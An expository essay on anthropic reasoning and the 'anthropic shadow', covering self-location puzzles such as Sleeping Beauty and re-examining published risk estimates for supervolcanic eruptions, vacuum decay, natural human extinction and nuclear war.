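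Anyone who denies the premise must accept that people could not give a fair coin even odds without first asking how the result would affect the number of people who ever live. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on this. That seems a strong reason to accept his premise, but philosophers have not settled the question.

They argue about it mostly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is to decide what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Thomas's principle gives 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday, which implies 1/3 before she learns this. "Halfers" think her credence should be 1/2 as soon as she wakes.

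Peter J. Lewis (2010), in *Credence and self-location*, says that people who answer 1/3 usually give up or modify principles about how credences should change over time, and those who answer 1/2 usually give up the Principal Principle. He proposes keeping all of these principles, with a credence of 1/2 in "heads" and 1/3 in "heads and it is Monday".

Not every halfer's view would help a defender of SSA. David Lewis thought that learning it was Monday gave Beauty information that overrode the known chance, so her credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The doomsday argument follows the same pattern. "Double halfers", whose position *Against Self-Location* (2024) favours, keep her credence at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. They essentially deny that learning who or when you are can be evidence about what the world is like, so on their view Jill would not raise her estimate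 of the risk when she learned that she was Jill.

### Neal's method and the test of companions

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal proposed a method that needs no reference class. You take account of everything you know, including all your memories, but only as the fact that someone with those memories exists, without adding that this person is you.

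Any given person is extremely unlikely to have exactly your memories, so a universe with twice as many people in your position is about twice as likely to contain someone who does. If the risk is either 50% or zero, and you start with a credence of 1/2 in each, Neal's method therefore lowers your credence in the 50% risk to 1/3 after one survival, the same as SIA. This result doesn't hold if the universe is so large that someone with your memories almost certainly exists either way. Your credence would then stay at 1/2, but ordinary scientific observations would also stop providing evidence. Neal sets such universes aside when he defends the method.

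He also suggests testing anthropic rules on imaginary "companions", who share all their information and so should reach the same conclusions. Suppose there are many Earths, each paired with a safe Mars, and the risk to every Earth was equally likely to have been 50% or zero. Reference classes include only people alive after the danger. If Jack, on a surviving Earth, counts only Earthlings, his probability that the risk was 50% stays at 1/2, because everyone in his class has survived under both hypotheses. If Jill, on the neighbouring Mars, counts only Martians, her probability falls to 1/3, because half of them would have a dead neighbour if the risk were 50%. The two then disagree despite knowing the same facts. If both count everyone, they agree on 2/5, and under SIA or Neal's method they agree on 1/3.

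A defender of the full shadow can answer that Jack has nobody to disagree with, because there are no Martians. But then Jack's estimate would fall from 1/2 to 2/5 if Martians did exist and he counted them, even though they have no effect on eruptions. Neal objects to this kind of dependence in general. Bostrom compares reference classes with priors, but Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, does not express beliefs about the world, so the choice of class should not change what anyone believes about the facts.

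SIA has a well-known problem, which Bostrom calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Suppose two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA would favour the first theory by a trillion to one, almost regardless of what experiments showed. Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows when the theories disagree about the size of the universe. When they disagree only about how densely observers populate it, he argues that the companion test supports the SIA answer. Hypotheses about the rate of eruptions differ only in density, because the number of planets is the same under each and only the share that still has inhabitants changes.

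## What happens to the published risk figures

### The factor of 5.5

The factor of 5.5 is the ratio of the true chance of an eruption, 1/2, to the fraction of past periods in which survivors would expect to find one, 1/11. Thomas accepts that ratio but denies that someone who finds eruptions in 1/11 of past periods should put the chance at 1/2.

Thomas identifies the error as base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is. Before survivors look at the geological record, they know that life has lasted a long time, which strongly suggests that P is close to zero. Finding some eruptions then raises their estimate from near zero to about 1/11.

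Suppose a record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and Q is still 0.1. Comparing P = 1/2 with P = 1/11 shows the size of the two effects.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Share of survivors who find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Chance of surviving and finding one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

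The bottom row gives the same odds as one head in 11 tosses of a coin. Anyone who looks only at the second row will wrongly think the record supports the higher figure. A longer record would not support it either. With ten eruptions in 110 periods, the second row would favour 1/2 by more than 800,000 to 1, but the first row would favour 1/11 by about 3 × 10^24 to 1.

The 2010 article's model of several disasters also gives the uncorrected answer. In that model, α is the chance of a disaster in each of N periods, β is the chance that a disaster is lethal, and k is the number of disasters in the record. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters is:

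(number of ways to choose k periods from N) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

Ćirković and colleagues assume that all values of α and β between 0 and 1 are initially equally likely. They do not calculate the resulting estimate of α, so the derivation here is new. The lethality β appears only in the last term, which is the same for every α, so it does not affect the estimate. The rest is the formula for k heads in N coin tosses, which gives α an average of (k + 1)/(N + 2). That average is 1/2 for two disasters in four periods, a case the article plots, and 1/6 for no disasters in four periods.

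(The article has a slip at this point. It correctly gives the overall probability of the record as 1/((1 + k)(1 + N)), but then multiplies by this number where it should divide. For two disasters in four periods, the probabilities would add up to 1/225 instead of 1. The slip affects every value of α equally, so it does not change the average.)

This model produces a shadow only if you treat survival as given and divide by its probability. If disasters are 90% lethal, this raises the average for a clean record over four periods from 0.17 to about 0.35. So even someone who accepts the correction would roughly double the estimate here, but would have no reason to multiply it by 5.5.

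The factor also depends on Ćirković and colleagues' illustrative assumption that only one Toba-sized eruption in ten would leave survivors. Later evidence suggests that such eruptions are much less deadly. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, and notes that most members of the great ape family went through no population bottleneck around that time.

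The philosopher Toby Ord gave his own figures in a 2020 interview about his book *The Precipice*, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 1 in 200 per century, and he puts the chance that one destroys humanity or its long-term potential at about 1 in 10,000. These figures imply that about 2% of such eruptions would be that bad. If Q is 98%, the correction cannot exceed a factor of 1.02. Ord judges that these eruptions are rarely fatal partly because humanity has survived, and a believer in the shadow would object to that inference. The evidence from other apes is harder to dismiss, because humans could have existed even if those apes had died out.

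### Vacuum decay and particle colliders

Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a state of lower energy. This "vacuum decay" would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that a particle collider could not set it off, because cosmic rays hit the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any collider would reach in the near future, and both have survived this for about 4.5 billion years.

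Ćirković and colleagues reply that this argument "should provide us no comfort", because nobody could survive vacuum decay. They find the same error in a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. They accept Hut and Rees's other point, that nature produces many more dangerous collisions than colliders do, but it shows only that colliders add a small fraction to the natural risk. That is not reassuring if the natural risk could be large.

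Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that does not depend on our survival. Such evidence is easy to find for some disasters. If stray black holes or "strangelets" (hypothetical particles that convert ordinary matter into more of their own kind) often destroyed planets, the other planets of the solar system would probably not all be intact. The survival of stars more than 10 billion years old is even better evidence, because a star would capture such objects more readily than a planet.

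Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, since nobody could see it coming or survive it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would have lasted long enough for a late planet to produce observers, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. They calculate the probability that an observer lives on a planet that formed as late as ours, and reject any decay rate that makes this probability too low. They conclude with 95% confidence that the typical time between events is at least 2.5 billion years.

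Thomas objects that this method takes the evolution of observers as given and uses only the Earth's late formation as evidence. It leaves out the fact that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Once that fact is included, the formation date adds no information about the decay rate, because the model treats the timing of planet formation as independent of that rate. Thomas gives a limit of 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, though the calculation gives a figure closer to 4.6 billion. The same formula gives the other figures in the last column below.

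| Confidence | Minimum typical time, from the Earth's late formation | Minimum typical time, from survival since the Big Bang |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

So the correction weakens the limit by less than a factor of two. The two approaches disagree far more about what we can infer from survival alone. Tegmark and Bostrom write that our survival does not seem to rule out vacuum decay every 10,000 years in a typical region, whereas on Thomas's view our survival overwhelmingly rules out decay at that rate.

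Thomas mistakenly calls 13.7 billion years the age of the Earth rather than the universe, but it is the right period for vacuum decay, which would have prevented the Earth from forming. For a catastrophe that can destroy only existing planets, the relevant period is the Earth's age, 4.6 billion years, and the limit at 95% confidence falls to about 1.5 billion years.

The physicist Adrian Kent used a similar distinction against the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. In his comment *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), he pointed out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet before it forms, so the Earth's formation date gives no information about the rate of asteroid impacts. Tegmark and Bostrom thank him in their revised version for spotting loopholes, and they rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent withdrew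 his comment two days after posting it.

Kent had also questioned Tegmark and Bostrom's figure for colliders. They put the annual risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion by assuming that these disasters would occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as colliders would cause them. The factor of a thousand came from a safety report, but that report's most cautious assumptions support only a factor of ten, which would raise the limit to 1 in 10 billion. The choice of factor changes the limit a hundredfold, much more than the choice of whether to correct for survival.

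Vacuum decay is the hardest case for critics of the shadow. Its rate would be the same everywhere, and there were no observers before the danger began, so SSA can leave a full shadow even with a broad reference class. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is useful because people who accept the shadow can accept it too, provided their reference class includes observers on planets that formed at other times. If they compared themselves only with observers living equally long after the Big Bang, they would learn nothing from the Earth's late formation. Ćirković and colleagues, who endorse this method, therefore cannot choose just any narrow class.

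### Natural human extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, including undiscovered ones. They assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about 1 in 10 if the extinction rate is 1 in 87,000 per year, and about 1 in a million if it is 1 in 14,000. They treat the lower rate as a moderately confident upper limit and the higher rate as a nearly certain one. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, tightens the first limit to 1 in 870,000.

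They then ask whether survivorship bias could undermine these limits. Perhaps humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and science, so that anyone able to study the question would find a long record behind them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this in four ways:

- Observers appear through a single chance event, which is equally likely at any time.
- The event becomes more likely over time, for example because the population grows.
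- Observers appear only after several chance events in sequence.
- Observers appear after a fixed amount of time.

The first model moves the limits by less than a factor of two, even if the event would normally take billions of years. If the extinction rate were very high, the few species that produced observers would have done so unusually quickly, and those observers would have a short history behind them. For example, if observers normally take a million years to appear but species typically die out within a thousand, the observers who do appear will usually have a history of about a thousand years. Our 200,000-year history would still be strong evidence against such a high rate.

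The fixed-time model rules out early observers, so only the time since observers appeared counts as evidence. The last row of this table is a new calculation that assumes observers took 195,000 years to appear.

| Assumption about observers | Moderately confident limit per year | Nearly certain limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| One chance event, however slow | about 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
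| A fixed 195,000 years | about 1 in 2,200 | about 1 in 360 |

The second and third models can also produce a large bias, but only if they make early observers almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The researchers also compare their limits with evidence that depends less on our survival. Even the highest extinction rate they cite for typical mammals, about 1 extinction per 560,000 years for each species, is well within the uncorrected limits.

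Ord made the same argument less formally in the interview. If the risk per century were high, almost everyone who wondered about it would live early in their species' history. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that humans could not have become clever enough to ask much sooner. This is essentially the fixed-time model, and Ord conceded that reference classes complicate the matter. He said that *The Precipice* does not actively use anthropic reasoning, but that some anthropic theories could create problems for its claims. Thomas cites the book for the view that the shadow leads to a form of survivorship bias.

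Thomas thinks that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had no bias to correct. Their modified calculation assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, then measures how much evidence the 200,000 years add. But lasting that long is already evidence of a low extinction rate. The calculation also leaves out that humans became observers before now. When Thomas includes everything we know, the likelihood of a given extinction rate is the original e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that surviving humans would have become observers by now. This chance is the same for every extinction rate, so it cancels, as the colour of the sky did in Crisford's example.

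All four models therefore give the published limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000. Because this includes the fixed-time model, Koehler's objection does not weaken the limits even if humans could not have become observers any sooner. A defender of SSA could still dispute this if many planets shared the same unknown extinction rate. But the rate for *Homo sapiens* depends partly on its diet, population size and range, which species on other planets need not share.

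### Short records and new dangers

These limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen. That is a reasonable assumption for most natural hazards, and Ord points out that humans are probably less vulnerable than when they all lived in Africa. The assumption is less clear for disease, because modern travel could spread an outbreak that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease could pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year only if modern conditions had multiplied the risk by at least 14.

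A clean record does not reduce the estimated risk to zero. If we start by assuming that the risk per century is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, 2,000 centuries without extinction give an average estimate of 1 in 2,002. This is close to the 1 in 2,000 that Ord uses as a rough upper limit on natural risk.

Human-made dangers have much shorter records. The world has gone about 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war. By the standard that gave Snyder-Beattie and colleagues their limit of 1 in 87,000, that record rules out only annual risks above about 1 in 35. The calculation assumes a constant risk, although arsenals, alliances and warning systems have changed.

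Near misses provide some further evidence. In a 2021 podcast quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, Julia Galef told Ord that she would have put the chance of war at about 25% in many Cold War near misses, but that so many lucky escapes made her doubt her judgment of them. If there were ten such incidents, the chance of escaping war in all of them would be about 6% if each had a 25% chance of causing war, and about 60% if each had a 5% chance. The escapes would then favour the lower figure by about 11 to 1. Even a believer in the full shadow could accept this for most nuclear wars, because they would leave survivors.

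The correction hardly changes Ord's overall estimate. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, mostly from engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Even if the total natural risk were as high as 1 in 2,000 per century, multiplying it by 5.5 would still leave it below 0.3%.

Turchin (2022) also applies the shadow to human-made risks. *A Pin and a Balloon* argues that we are more likely to live in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue, so that small human actions could trigger runaway global warming. This argument depends on treating the climate's long stability as luck. If survival counts as evidence, that stability is a reason to think the climate is robust, though it is weaker evidence about conditions that humans have created for the first time.

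akarlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea to the future. The essay relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, a version of SSA that treats you as a random sample from moments of experience instead of from observers. Futures in which civilisation survives would contain far more of these moments, including memories and simulations of the present, so akarlin infers that we probably live in a world that survives. If advanced AI is both near and likely to kill everyone, something must then delay it, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. akarlin acknowledges that the assumption may be false, and that AI may turn out to be safe or far off.

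In the comments, a reader called Ape in the coat compared this to believing that God protects civilisation, and argued that a theory that implies prophecy is real is probably wrong. Another commenter, avturchin, objected that even on akarlin's assumptions, the war would have to delay AI for something like a thousand years, so that enough people could live in the meantime to outnumber those who lived before the war. akarlin expected a conventional war to delay AI by perhaps five years.

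The essay also assumes much more than the original argument for a shadow, which does not imply that survivors are protected from future disasters. SSA does not imply this either, since on its own it leads to the doomsday argument's conclusion that the future is probably short. akarlin avoids this conclusion only by supposing that later civilisations will remember or simulate large numbers of people like us.
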